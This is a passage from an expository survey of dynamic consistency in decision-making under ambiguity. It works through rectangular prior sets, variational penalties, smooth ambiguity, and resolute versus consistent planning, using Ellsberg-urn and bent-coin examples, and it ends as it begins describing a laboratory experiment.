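The score $I$ determines $M$. If $f$ pays a constant $c_j$ throughout each $A_j$, its continuation values are those constants, so $M(c_1, \dots, c_k)$ must equal the score that $I$ gives $f$. The equation therefore holds exactly when replacing the payoffs after each piece of news by their continuation value leaves the score under $I$ unchanged. The midpoint rule fails this test because it gives (8, 4, 0, 6) a score of 4 and its replacement, (6, 6, 3, 3), a score of 4.5.

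The continuation value of a gamble at $A_j$ must be the sure amount that could replace the gamble there without changing the score of the whole vector. This amount may depend on what the vector pays elsewhere, in which case no continuation value exists.

Suppose that a single unknown probability $p$ governs both moves in the two-move example, as it would for a bent coin tossed twice, and that the decision maker admits every $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected payoff of (8, 4, 0, 6) is

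$$8p^2 + 4p(1-p) + 6(1-p)^2 = 10p^2 - 8p + 6,$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.4$, so the maxmin score is 4.4. Now put a sure amount $x$ in place of the gamble between 0 and 6 that follows a down move. The lowest expected payoff of (8, 4, $x$, $x$) is $2.24 + 0.6x$, which equals 4.4 when $x$ is 3.6. But if the payoffs after an up move were both 0, the worst probability would be 0.6, the vector (0, 0, 0, 6) would score 0.96, and the sure amount that matches it would be only 2.4.

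The same gamble is therefore worth 3.6 or 2.4, depending on payoffs that can no longer be reached after the down move. When the other branch pays 8 and 4, the gamble is a hedge, because a low $p$ makes the good branch less likely but raises the chance of getting the 6 after a down move.

This causes trouble when the decision maker has a choice. Suppose they can swap the gamble for a sure 3 if the first move is down. At the start, keeping the gamble scores 4.4 and swapping scores 4.04, so they plan to keep it. A down move doesn't change the range for $p$, because each candidate $p$ gives the same probabilities for the second move whatever happened on the first. But the gamble by itself is now worth 2.4, so they take the 3 instead of keeping the gamble as planned.

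In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2024), Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko state the requirement as a condition on choices made at the start. If two vectors differ only on $A_j$, the preference between them must not depend on their shared payoffs outside $A_j$. The condition combines dynamic consistency with consequentialism, the principle that payoffs which can no longer occur should not matter.

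### Rectangular prior sets

For maxmin objectives the answer is a condition on the prior set, which Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, call rectangularity. Let $P$ be the prior set and let $P_{A_j}$ contain the Bayesian updates of all its members after $A_j$. In a tree with two stages, $P$ is rectangular if

$$P = \Big\{ \sum_j m(A_j)\, p_j \;:\; m \in P,\; p_j \in P_{A_j} \Big\}.$$

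Combining the probabilities of the first-stage events from one member of $P$ with the conditional probabilities after $A_1$ from another and those after $A_2$ from a third gives a prior that is still in $P$. With more stages, the same has to hold at every point of the tree. Every prior set lies inside the set on the right, since all the parts can come from the same member. Rectangularity therefore requires only that $P$ contain the set on the right.

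If $P$ is rectangular, the lowest expected payoff splits:

$$\min_{p \in P} \mathbb{E}_p[f] = \min_{m \in P} \sum_j m(A_j) \Big( \min_{p_j \in P_{A_j}} \mathbb{E}_{p_j}[f] \Big).$$

The weights $m(A_j)$ are never negative, and the choice of $p_1$ doesn't restrict the choice of $p_2$, so one can minimise inside each bracket first.

The converse holds because two closed convex prior sets that give every payoff vector the same maxmin score must be the same set. (We can assume a prior set is convex because adding mixtures of its members never changes a score.) The step-by-step score is the lowest expected payoff over all the combinations, so if it always equals the score over $P$, then $P$ already contains all the combinations.

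Under Epstein and Schneider's theorem, a decision maker's rankings of plans at every point in the tree satisfy a set of axioms exactly when they come from a maxmin objective with a rectangular prior set, with every prior updated by Bayes' rule. The axioms require each ranking to depend only on what the decision maker knows and on payoffs that can still occur. Each ranking must also obey Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin choice, which include a taste for hedging. Attitudes to known risks do not change with the date or the state, and every event counts as possible. The rankings must also be dynamically consistent, which means that if two plans agree up to now and one is at least as good at every point that can come next, it is at least as good now, and strictly better now if it is strictly better at one of those points.

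A prior set that is not rectangular can always be enlarged until it is. At each point in the tree, the updated priors give a set of probability distributions over the next move. The enlarged set contains every distribution formed by picking one member of the set at each point, where the pick at one point does not restrict the picks at others. Epstein and Schneider show that this is the smallest rectangular set containing the original.

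For the bent coin, the collection is the range from 0.4 to 0.6 at all three points where a move is due. If the choice at each point is free, the worst choices are 0.4 at the start, 0.4 after an up move and 0.6 after a down move. They lower the score from 4.4 to 3.68, the same maxmin score that the recursion gave for a new urn at every move. They also give "up, then down" a probability of 0.24 and "down, then up" a probability of 0.36. A coin with a fixed bias gives the two equal probabilities, so the worst case is a coin whose bias changes with the result of the first toss.

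The enlarged set contains the original one, so a step-by-step maxmin score is never higher than the score of the whole vector.

Epstein and Schneider stress that rectangularity barely limits beliefs about the next step. Any choice of the admitted one-step probabilities after every history generates exactly one rectangular set. Their basic example is an "ambiguous random walk", which moves up or down by one with a probability known only to lie in some interval around 1/2. They also describe a model in which the range of admitted forecasts widens after surprising observations and then slowly narrows. Applied models usually specify ambiguity one step at a time, so they satisfy rectangularity automatically.

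### Ellsberg's urn with an early message

The condition excludes some natural prior sets. Epstein and Schneider's example is Ellsberg's urn, where the proportions of blue and green balls are unknown. The decision maker thinks the probability of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Someone draws a ball and, before revealing its colour, tells the decision maker whether it is green.

One bet pays 1 on red or green, and another pays 1 on blue or green. At the start, the first bet's lowest value is 1/2, when blue has probability 1/2. The second is worth 2/3 whatever the mix of blue and green, so the decision maker prefers it, as most people do in Ellsberg's original version.

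Suppose the ball is not green. The probability of red is then $\tfrac13 / (\tfrac13 + \tfrac12) = 0.4$ if blue had probability 1/2, and 2/3 if blue had probability 1/6. The bet on red or green therefore scores 0.4, while the bet on blue or green scores only 1/3. If the ball is green, both bets pay 1. So the bet on red or green is better after one message and equally good after the other, yet it is worse at the start.

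The enlarged set combines every allowed probability of "not green", from 1/2 to 5/6, with every allowed probability of red given "not green", from 0.4 to 2/3. The worst case for the bet on red or green is still $1 - \tfrac56 \times 0.6 = \tfrac12$. The worst case for the bet on blue or green is now $1 - \tfrac56 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac49$.

| Bet | Start, original set | After "not green" | Start, enlarged set |
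|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 1/2 | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

The enlarged set restores consistency by reversing the initial ranking, which is the one most people find intuitive. The ranking reverses because the set no longer fixes the probability of red at 1/3, even though 30 of the 90 balls are known to be red. It combines the 5/6, which is right only if half the balls are blue, with the 2/3, which is right only if a sixth of them are, and so allows red a probability of 5/9. At the other extreme, it allows red a probability of 1/5, so a plain bet on red is worth 1/5 instead of 1/3.

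Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the decision maker first learns whether the ball is red, the original set is rectangular, because the probability of red is a single number and the uncertainty about blue and green enters only at the later step.

### Penalties in place of sets

Variational preferences replace the prior set with a penalty $c(p)$, so the condition for splitting becomes a condition on penalties. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, find it. With two stages and no discounting, it reads

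$$c(p) = \min_{p' :\, p'(A_j) = p(A_j) \text{ for all } j} c(p') \;+\; \sum_j p(A_j)\, c_{A_j}\big(p(\cdot \mid A_j)\big).$$

The first term is the smallest penalty on any distribution with the same first-stage probabilities as $p$. The second is the expected later penalty on $p$'s conditional probabilities. Maccheroni and colleagues explain the equation through an imaginary opponent who picks the probabilities to hurt the decision maker and incurs the penalty for doing so. The opponent could choose $p$ immediately, or could choose a distribution with a lower penalty and the same first-stage probabilities, then incur a further penalty to change the rest after the news arrives. Under the equation, the second approach never has a lower total expected penalty, which is why they call it the no-gain condition. If all penalties are zero or infinite, the condition reduces to rectangularity.

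The relative entropy penalty of the multiplier rule satisfies the condition for every reference distribution $q$. Writing out the logarithms gives

$$R(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p(A_j) \ln \frac{p(A_j)}{q(A_j)} + \sum_j p(A_j)\, R\big(p(\cdot \mid A_j)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid A_j)\big).$$

The first sum is the smallest entropy that a distribution with these first-stage probabilities can have, and a distribution attains it by keeping $q$'s conditional probabilities. The closed formula gives the same result more quickly. The continuation value at $A_j$ is $-\theta \ln \mathbb{E}_q[e^{-f/\theta} \mid A_j]$. When we apply the formula again to these values, the exponential cancels the logarithm, leaving the average of the conditional averages of $e^{-f/\theta}$, which equals the overall average by the law of iterated expectations. With $\theta = 4$ and fair moves, the vector (8, 4, 0, 6) scores 3.36 by either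 calculation.

Maccheroni and colleagues point out that the penalty behind mean–variance preferences, which is common in finance, is not recursive. The quadratic cost $20(p - 1/2)^2$ in the variational example is a one-step penalty of this kind. It subtracts a twentieth of the variance from the mean. Applied to the whole vector, which has mean 4.5 and variance 8.75, it gives 4.06, whereas applying it step by step gave 4.04. The deductions of 0.2 after an up move and 0.45 after a down move widen the gap between the two branches, which increases the variance deducted at the last stage of the backward calculation. The difference between the two scores is small here but grows with the stakes.

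In the multiplier case, if the decision maker applies one penalty $\theta$ to the whole path of discounted payoffs, Maccheroni and colleagues show that the penalty in the recursion has to be $\theta \beta^{-t}$ at date $t$. This penalty grows, so the decision maker becomes less cautious over time about gambles of a given size. Many models instead use the same penalty at every date, which scores whole paths differently. In the earlier example with a payment of 9 and then 0 or 16, a constant one-step penalty gave 10.35 for a late coin toss and 11.26 for an early one. A single penalty of 4 on the discounted total gives 11.26 for both.

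### Why adding a constant must not matter

The results so far start from a particular formula. Marinacci and colleagues ask what remains possible if one assumes only that the decision maker has a recursive utility with the additive aggregator and respects monotonicity. Under monotonicity, if one plan's payoff stream is at least as good as another's in every terminal state, that plan ranks at least as high.

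A short argument shows how much these two assumptions demand. Compare a payment of $k$ today followed by an uncertain payoff $f$ tomorrow with nothing today and $f + k/\beta$ tomorrow. The discounted total is the same in every state, so monotonicity makes the plans equally good. The recursion values the first at $k + \beta M(f)$ and the second at $\beta M(f + k/\beta)$. Hence

$$M(f + k/\beta) = M(f) + k/\beta.$$

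This property is translation invariance, which means that adding a constant to every payoff raises the certainty equivalent by that constant. Maxmin, variational and multiplier rules have it, but the Kreps–Porteus rule with square roots does not. In the same coin example, that rule gave 13 to a sure 9 followed by 0 or 16, but 16 to a gamble between 9 and 25. It would still rank the gamble higher if the sure payment were 10, even though the first plan would then pay more in total however the coin fell.

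Marinacci and colleagues prove that monotone recursive preferences always have two representations. One applies a one-step certainty equivalent $I_{+1}$ period by period, and the other applies a certainty equivalent $I_0$ to the discounted utility of the whole plan. Both are translation invariant, and they satisfy

$$I_0\Big(\sum_{t \ge 1} \beta^t u(h_t)\Big) = \beta\, I_{+1}\Big(s \mapsto \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, I_0\Big(\sum_{t \ge 1} \beta^t u(h_t^s)\Big)\Big).$$

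Here $h$ is a consumption plan, and $h^s$ is the same plan after the first shock turns out to be $s$. The factors of $\beta$ convert between today's units and tomorrow's. Without them, the equation is the test from the start of this section, with continuation values given by $I_0$. If both certainty equivalents are ordinary averages, the equation is the law of iterated expectations. If both are minima over prior sets, it expresses the idea behind rectangularity, and Marinacci and colleagues call it generalized rectangularity.

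Conversely, if $I_0$ is translation invariant and some $I_{+1}$ solves the equation, the preferences are dynamically consistent. An experimenter could therefore estimate $I_0$ from choices between whole plans and check for a solution, without watching people revise their plans. Translation invariance alone would not be enough, because the midpoint rule is translation invariant but the equation has no solution for it.

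The version above assumes a new urn in every period. Marinacci and colleagues extend it to people who learn. Each history then has its own equation and its own pair of certainty equivalents, which are still translation invariant.

Translation invariance means that the decision maker has constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Raising every outcome by the same amount of utility does not change their reluctance to take an ambiguous gamble. This is restrictive, since one might expect a wealthy household to worry less than a poor one about the same ambiguous investment. Aversion to ordinary risk in money can still vary with wealth, through the curvature of $u$. A modeller who wants ambiguity aversion to fall as people get better off has to give up either the recursion or monotonicity, and without monotonicity a decision maker may turn down a plan that pays more in every state than the one they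 choose.

Marinacci and colleagues prove that only variational preferences remain if the decision maker also values hedging, meaning that a mixture of two equally good plans is at least as good as either. This condition makes the certainty equivalent concave, and any concave, translation-invariant certainty equivalent can be written as a minimum of expected payoff plus a penalty.

### What is left for smooth ambiguity

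Savochkin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the smooth ambiguity model by a different route. They apply the smooth formula to whole payoff vectors, with a strictly concave $\phi$, and ask when it meets the condition on choices for one early message. Under a technical assumption about models that give an event a probability close to zero, $\phi$ must be exponential unless the probability of the message is unambiguous or no ambiguity is left once the message has arrived. The exponential form has constant absolute ambiguity aversion.

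Even the exponential form works only with special beliefs. The ranking of continuations after a message must not depend on the message's probability. The bent coin does not meet this condition, because a model that makes an up move more likely on the first toss also makes it more likely on the second.

Savochkin and colleagues construct beliefs under which the score can be broken into one-step scores. Four states come in two pairs, and the first pair has probability 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weight on each. When it is 1/3, the odds within the pair are 2 to 1 or 1 to 2, with equal weight. When it is 2/3, the odds are 2 to 1, even, or 1 to 2, with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which is the result of drawing twice from the first case and averaging the probabilities. Doubling the pair's probability doubles its influence on the total, and an exponential rule deducts more than twice as much for a doubled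 gamble. Averaging two draws reduces the ambiguity by just enough to cancel the excess deduction. It is hard to think of evidence that would lead someone to such beliefs, and Savochkin and colleagues call the set of workable cases narrower than one would hope for.

When the condition fails, the decision maker may pay to avoid information. Savochkin and colleagues show this for Ellsberg's urn with $\phi(x) = \ln(1 + x)$ and uniform weights on all the possible mixtures. At the start, a 100-dollar bet on the two unknown colours is worth a sure 66.7 dollars, and a 100-dollar bet on red or one of the unknown colours is worth 63.8. If the decision maker learns that the unknown colour in the second bet did not come up, and updates each model without changing the weights, the values become 39.1 and 52.4, so the decision maker now prefers the second bet. Somebody who foresees this switch would pay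 up to about 2.90 dollars not to hear the message.

The recursive smooth rule avoids this problem because it applies the formula anew at each step. The theorem implies that the scores it gives whole payoff vectors are, in general, not smooth ambiguity scores.

| Rule for (8, 4, 0, 6) | Whole vector | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Average, fair moves | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Midpoint of best and worst | 4 | 4.5 |
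| Maxmin, one $p$ for both moves | 4.4 | 3.68 |
| Maxmin, $p$ free at each point | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Mean minus a twentieth of the variance | 4.06 | 4.04 |
| Multiplier, penalty 4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Smooth, square root, one $p$ of 0.4 or 0.6 | 4.60 | 4.58 |

The step-by-step figure in the last row updates the weights on the two models by Bayes' rule.

### Is the enlarged set a distortion?

Epstein and Schneider defend rectangular sets by distinguishing the models a person considers possible from the prior set that describes the person's choices. In their view, the prior set also reflects how the person reasons, and someone who reasons by backward induction will act as if the set were rectangular. For example, a person may consider possible all distributions within a certain relative entropy of a reference model. That set is not rectangular, but one can use its one-step probabilities to build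 the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Both sets give the same value to every bet that the next piece of news settles.

They concede that dynamic consistency is problematic for the urn. For the entropy example, they know of no sensible choice that the enlarged set rules out, but they admit they cannot prove that none exists.

In the bent coin example, every bias from 0.4 to 0.6 gives the vector (8, 4, 0, 6) an expected payoff of at least 4.4, but its score under the enlarged set is 3.68. A person who uses that set would choose a sure 4 over the gamble, even though the sure 4 is worse under every model they believe possible. Statisticians call such a choice inadmissible.

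Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, give a starker example and defend the enlargement anyway. An urn holds 100 balls in four colours, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet pays 1 on blue or yellow. Its expected payoff is exactly 1/2 whatever the urn's composition, so at the start it is a perfect hedge. The decision maker first learns whether the ball is one of red and blue or one of yellow and pink. In either case the chance of winning could then be anything from 0 to 1, and a cautious person would rather have a sure 1/2. Dynamic consistency then requires them to prefer the sure 1/2 at the start as well. Under the enlarged set the bet's score is 0, much lower than this preference requires, because the set allows the numbers of red and yellow balls to differ.

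Ceron and Vergopoulos argue that the bet is ambiguous because the person will have to live through a stage at which its odds are unknown. They replace dynamic consistency with two weaker principles. First, the person uses the known facts to choose between plans that depend only on the next piece of news. Second, the person prefers a plan with no ambiguity left after that news unless, after some message, the facts clearly favour the alternative. Together these principles imply that the person uses the smallest rectangular set. Someone who thinks that a hedge at the start is still a hedge will reject the second principle, so the axioms don't settle the disagreement.

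The answer depends largely on whether the decision maker knows anything that links different points in the tree. If each step uses a new urn, nothing links the steps, and the prior set is already rectangular, so it needs no enlargement before calculating backward. A fixed number of red balls, or a single coin with an unknown bias, does link them, and enlarging the prior set to make it rectangular discards that link. In Siniscalchi's example, a bet on a coin of unknown bias pays 1 for heads on the first toss and 1 for tails on the second. Without discounting, its expected total is 1 whatever the bias, but the recursive score is below 1 because it deducts for ambiguity at each toss separately.

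Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, whom Ceron and Vergopoulos quote, object to making good behaviour depend on the order of the news. They argue that a sensible theory of updating should not cover only the information structures for which it works. Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, replies that consistency should apply to the contingencies that the decision maker actually plans for, and that its conflict with ambiguity then disappears.

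Penalties can also handle the problem. Sargent (2019) describes a tension between dynamic consistency and admissibility and resolves it with the preferences of Maccheroni and colleagues. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020) describes a decision maker with preferences of this kind, who has a set of carefully specified models and also worries about vaguer alternatives statistically close to them.

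Savochkin and colleagues quote Siniscalchi's 2009 remark that a modeller can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and complete freedom in describing ambiguity attitudes, but not all three. Rectangular sets and no-gain penalties restrict the ambiguity attitudes that can be described.

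## What happens when the score cannot be broken up?

Someone who accepts neither restriction can get two different values from the same decision tree. The commitment value is the best score a person can get by fixing a whole strategy at the start, and the recursive value is the score they get by working backwards one step at a time. When the two differ, the person has to choose which one to act on. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to choose, and each has a drawback.

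### A hedge that backward calculation misses

Fargier and colleagues show the gap with a fair coin and an Ellsberg urn. A third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. After the coin toss, the decision maker bets on the colour of one ball, choosing between red and black after heads and between red and yellow after tails. A winning bet on black or yellow pays 1, while a winning bet on red pays slightly less, $1-\varepsilon$. The objective is maxmin.

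Working backwards, a bet on black after heads scores 0, because there may be no black balls, and a bet on red scores $(1-\varepsilon)/3$. After tails the comparison between yellow and red is the same. The decision maker therefore bets on red both times, for a score of $(1-\varepsilon)/3$. But the strategy "black after heads, yellow after tails" wins with probability

$$\tfrac12 P(\text{black}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{yellow}) = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac13,$$

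whatever the mix of black and yellow. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the four strategies compare as follows:

| After heads, after tails | If no ball is black | If no ball is yellow | Whole-vector score | Step-by-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Black, yellow | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Black, red | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Red, yellow | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

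The worst urn for a bet on black has no black balls, and the worst urn for a bet on yellow has no yellow balls. No urn can lack both colors, but the backward calculation assumes the first urn after heads and the second after tails because it scores each bet before combining them. The score on the heads branch therefore leaves out the bet on yellow after tails, which hedges the bet on black.

The loss here is only $\varepsilon/3$, but it can be much larger. If a sure payment of 0.01 replaces the red bets, backward calculation selects the 0.01 both times, while the commitment value is still 1/3.

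### Scoring one strategy can already be hard

With known probabilities, scoring a fixed strategy takes one pass through the tree. Fargier and colleagues prove that scoring one under maxmin is NP-hard when the same uncertain event can appear in several branches. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists for every such tree, because it would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

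The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a strategy. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of statements can be made true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is satisfied. In the tree, chance first picks a clause, each with the same known probability, and then settles its three statements one after another, which gives eight endpoints per clause. The one endpoint that makes the clause false has a payoff of 1, and the other seven have a payoff of 0. The probability that a statement is true can be anything from 0 to 1, but it must be the same in every clause where the statement appears.

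If the puzzle has a solution, setting each probability to 1 or 0 to match it prevents chance from ever reaching a paying endpoint, so the strategy scores 0. Conversely, if the strategy scores 0, every path to a paying endpoint has a step with probability 0. Every clause then holds if we make statements with probability 1 true, make those with probability 0 false, and give the rest either value. Anyone who can tell whether the strategy scores 0 can therefore solve the puzzle.

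The problem is hard because a statement must have the same probability everywhere it appears. Otherwise, one could minimise within each clause separately, and the score would immediately be 0. Fargier and colleagues use optimisation software to evaluate strategies in linked trees, but the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of distinct uncertain events. Their result concerns the worst case, and problems with only a coin and one urn are easy.

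### Sticking to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 for resolute choice, which he described, in a passage Jaffray quotes, as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". In the simplest version, the person picks the best strategy at the start and carries it out. In the coin-and-urn tree, they bet on black after heads, even though they would rather bet on red if they looked only at what can still happen.

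Jaffray sees the main problem as psychological. A person who has just seen heads has no obvious reason to follow a plan made earlier, and game theorists would normally predict that the person will do what they now prefer. But the successive selves of one person share many interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier than between strangers.

A resolute person must also take into account branches that can no longer occur. In a variation that Jaffray suggests, the choice after tails is between red and black instead of red and yellow. Black no longer hedges anything, so the best plan is to bet on red after either result. After heads, the resolute person now bets on red, whereas before they bet on black. The urn, the coin toss and the bets available after heads are the same in both cases, so their choice changes only because of the bets they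 would have been offered after tails.

The selves can cooperate without fully obeying the first plan. Jaffray's weakest version requires each self only to choose decisions that belong to some undominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another feasible one never has a lower payoff and sometimes has a higher one. This requirement stops the person from paying to avoid information or to return to a position they have already left. The resulting strategy can still be dominated, because its first step may come from one undominated strategy and its second from another.

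In a stronger version, the person first lists strategies that each have the highest expected payoff under some set of positive probabilities. Ordinary backward calculation finds these strategies, and none is dominated. The person then works backward through the tree, using their own cautious criterion to choose only among continuations that keep them on a listed strategy. The final strategy is undominated, but its value can still be lower than the commitment value.

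### Planning around one's later choices

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi takes the change of mind as given and proposes that a person who foresees it use consistent planning, an approach that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s. The person works out what they will want at each later point and chooses the best plan among those they will actually follow. Each later choice depends only on what is still possible, so the method keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency.

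A consistent planner in the coin-and-urn tree knows they will bet on red, and expects a score of $(1-\varepsilon)/3$. They would give up as much as $\varepsilon/3$ of score to have somebody remove the red bets, leaving only black and yellow.

A decision maker may also pay to avoid free information. In an example from *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The decision maker can bet on "black or yellow" or "red or yellow" for a prize of 10. Without further information, the lowest expected payoff is 10/3 for "black or yellow" and 20/3 for "red or yellow", so they choose "red or yellow".

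Now someone offers to tell them, before they bet, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the probability of black is between 1/3 and 1, so black is worth 10/3 and red is worth 0, and they will bet on black. They know in advance that accepting the news means ending up with "black or yellow", which they value at 10/3 before hearing it. They refuse the news, and would pay up to 10/3, half the value of their bet, not to hear it.

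Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who chose not to look at available data should be embarrassed. Siniscalchi replies that refusing the data also ensures that the decision maker will carry out the plan they now prefer, so the refusal shows that they value commitment, not that they dislike information. Similarly, choosing an even chance of winning 10 over a sure 2 does not show a taste for risk, because the gamble also pays more on average. Someone who could commit to a plan would never be worse off with the data, since they could commit to ignoring it.

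A change to the example separates the two effects. Without news, the person can now bet on "black or yellow" or on red alone, and the better bet is worth 10/3. With news, they can choose again after each message. Betting on red if the ball is not yellow and on yellow if it is would be worth 20/3, so the news is worth 10/3 to someone who can commit to that plan. Someone who cannot commit will switch to black when the ball is not yellow and end up with 10/3, so the news is worth nothing to them.

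People also want to commit in other settings, as when a smoker flushes away their cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison. They argue that addiction is a physical constraint that a person can't reason away, whereas a way of handling ambiguity is a mental model that a person can change once they see where it leads. Siniscalchi answers that a person who disliked their preferences on reflection would already have changed them, and that theorists should study only preferences that survive such reflection. He also sees no objective test by which the urge to smoke would justify commitment but the urge to bet on black would not. His argument defends people who have reflected and still want to switch, but it doesn't help someone who is still deciding whether to be that kind of person.

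Both sides reject naive choice, in which the person doesn't foresee the switch. Such a person might pay a small fee to enter a branch, planning to bet on "red or yellow" there, and then switch to "black or yellow", which they could have had without the fee.

Consistent planning can lead to a similar loss. In a version of the coin-and-urn tree from Jaffray, the prizes are 100, and the bets on black and yellow come with a sure bonus of 2. Instead of playing the tree, the decision maker can take a single bet that wins in the same cases as "black after heads, yellow after tails" but has a bonus of 1. They foresee that they would bet on red inside the tree, which scores 33.3, so they take the single bet, which scores 34.3. The black-and-yellow strategy inside the tree would have paid 1 more whatever happened. An observer would say they gave away 1 for nothing, but a consistent planner can answer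 that this strategy was never available to them, because they would not have followed it.

### Updating so that the plan stays optimal

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed in 2007 that the decision maker should update their prior set so that the initial plan stays optimal. Like a resolute person, this decision maker keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism, but their updated preferences support the plan, so they do not need willpower to carry it out. Hanany and Klibanoff characterise all the updating rules that keep the plan optimal. In one of them, the decision maker discards just enough priors for the plan to remain a best choice.

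In the coin-and-urn tree with 90 balls and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the decision maker plans to bet on black after heads. The bet on red is worth 0.3, so the bet on black must be worth at least 0.3, and the decision maker discards every mix with fewer than 27 black balls. After tails, they discard every mix with fewer than 27 yellow balls. Their beliefs about the urn therefore depend on how the coin landed, even though the coin is unrelated to the urn.

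Al-Najjar and Weinstein give an example with a sunk cost. One third of the balls in the urn are again black. The decision maker first chooses whether to pay 3 for an extra prize of 10 if the ball is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow and, if it is not, bet on black or red for a prize of 10. Paying and then betting on red scores 20/3 − 3 = 11/3, which beats the 10/3 from not paying and betting on black, so they pay and plan to bet on red.

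If the ball is not yellow and they update every prior, red is worth 0 and they want to switch to black. To prevent this, they discard the priors under which red has a probability below 1/6. Given that the ball is not yellow, red and black then each have a probability of at least 1/3, so red is as good as black and they have no reason to switch.

If the extra prize had cost more than 10/3, they would have turned it down, planned to bet on black and kept all the priors. After the same news about the same urn, the probability of red could then have been as low as 0. An outside observer would see the bet depend on money already spent, which is the sunk cost fallacy.

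Siniscalchi thinks that the cost matters only because it determines which plan is best at the start, and that a model of this kind is supposed to make beliefs depend on the plan. But he shares some of the discomfort and gives an example he finds more telling. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 30 are red, and the rest are yellow. The decision maker learns whether the drawn ball is yellow and, if it is not, bets on black or red for a prize of 1.

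If a yellow ball pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on black, and the person keeps every prior, so the probability of red given that the ball is not yellow can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If a yellow ball pays 1, planning to bet on red is tied for best, and the person can stick to that plan only by discarding every prior except the one with 30 balls of each colour, which removes all ambiguity about black and red. The result doesn't depend on the tie, because allowing very slightly more red balls makes red the only best plan and still leaves almost no ambiguity. Siniscalchi objects that ambiguity is supposed to reflect the quality of a person's information, which is the same in both cases.

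This kind of updating doesn't save any calculation either. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that the decision maker has to find the best initial plan before they can know which priors to discard, so the updated beliefs only confirm the plan they have already chosen. Under expected utility, a person can wait for the news and solve only the part of the decision tree they have reached.

### Removing the conflict

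By Epstein and Schneider's theorem, a decision maker who uses only rectangular prior sets never faces the conflict. For the coin and the urn, the smallest rectangular set lets the mix of black and yellow differ between heads and tails. Black after heads and yellow after tails then scores 0 from the start. The best plan is red both times, at 0.3, so the commitment value has fallen to the recursive value. The person would take a sure 0.31 instead of playing the tree, even though one strategy in it pays 1 with probability exactly 1/3.

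According to Siniscalchi, this has been the most popular approach in applied work. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject it because it provides no guidance for someone whose news does not suit their prior set.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that ambiguity aversion itself should be rejected. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after seeing a full analysis of the decision that adds no new information. People who prefer known odds in Ellsberg's urn may feel comfortable about that single choice, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect them to feel less comfortable once they see that it commits them to refusing free information, honouring sunk costs or distorting their beliefs.

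One explanation for why so many people make the Ellsberg choices anyway comes from everyday experience. Someone who offers a bet on a horse or a used car often knows more than the other person or can influence the odds, so caution about unknown odds is a good habit. People carry that habit into the laboratory, where nobody is trying to beat them.

Expected utility with a single prior removes every problem described above. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 bets on black after heads and yellow after tails because both pay slightly more than red, and this happens to be the hedge. But if the choice after tails were between red and black, the same person would bet on black both times to gain the extra $\varepsilon$, and would win nothing if the urn had no black balls. They must also settle on 1/3 without having been told anything about the mix.

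For a special issue of *Economics and Philosophy*, the editors invited prominent contributors to the field to respond to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique, then invited the two to write a rejoinder (Bonanno, van Hees and colleagues 2009, *Introduction to the Special Issue of Economics and Philosophy on Ambiguity Aversion*). Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, objects that many of the critique's key arguments do not apply to quite a few of the newer ambiguity models. Klaus Nehring proposes that rational choice under ambiguity should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity. In his view, robust choice depends on context and may legitimately break the usual consistency rules. Ambiguity aversion is what remains if one insists on those rules, and he calls it a "semi-rational response".

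Siniscalchi replies that Al-Najjar and Weinstein have expressed a taste for certain models but have not found a flaw in other people's preferences. He also doubts that misapplied habits explain the evidence, since experimenters have found Ellsberg's pattern among people of different countries, ages and backgrounds, and some have tried to control for suspicion. The respondents who stood by their choices in Ellsberg's informal survey give Siniscalchi some support, but Ellsberg had not shown them what those choices would imply once they received new information.

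Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the ambiguity literature exposed a real weakness in the Bayesian method, which does not specify what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

### What people do

An experiment can show whether people stick to their plans or ignore branches that can no longer occur. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, tested 90 people in Mannheim, nearly all of them students. A bucket held 30 balls, 10 yellow and the other 20 blue or green in unknown proportion. Participants bet on the color of a ball drawn from it, choosing between yellow and blue, and between "yellow or green" and "blue or green". They then made both choices again, assuming the ball was not green. Each winning bet paid 4 euros.

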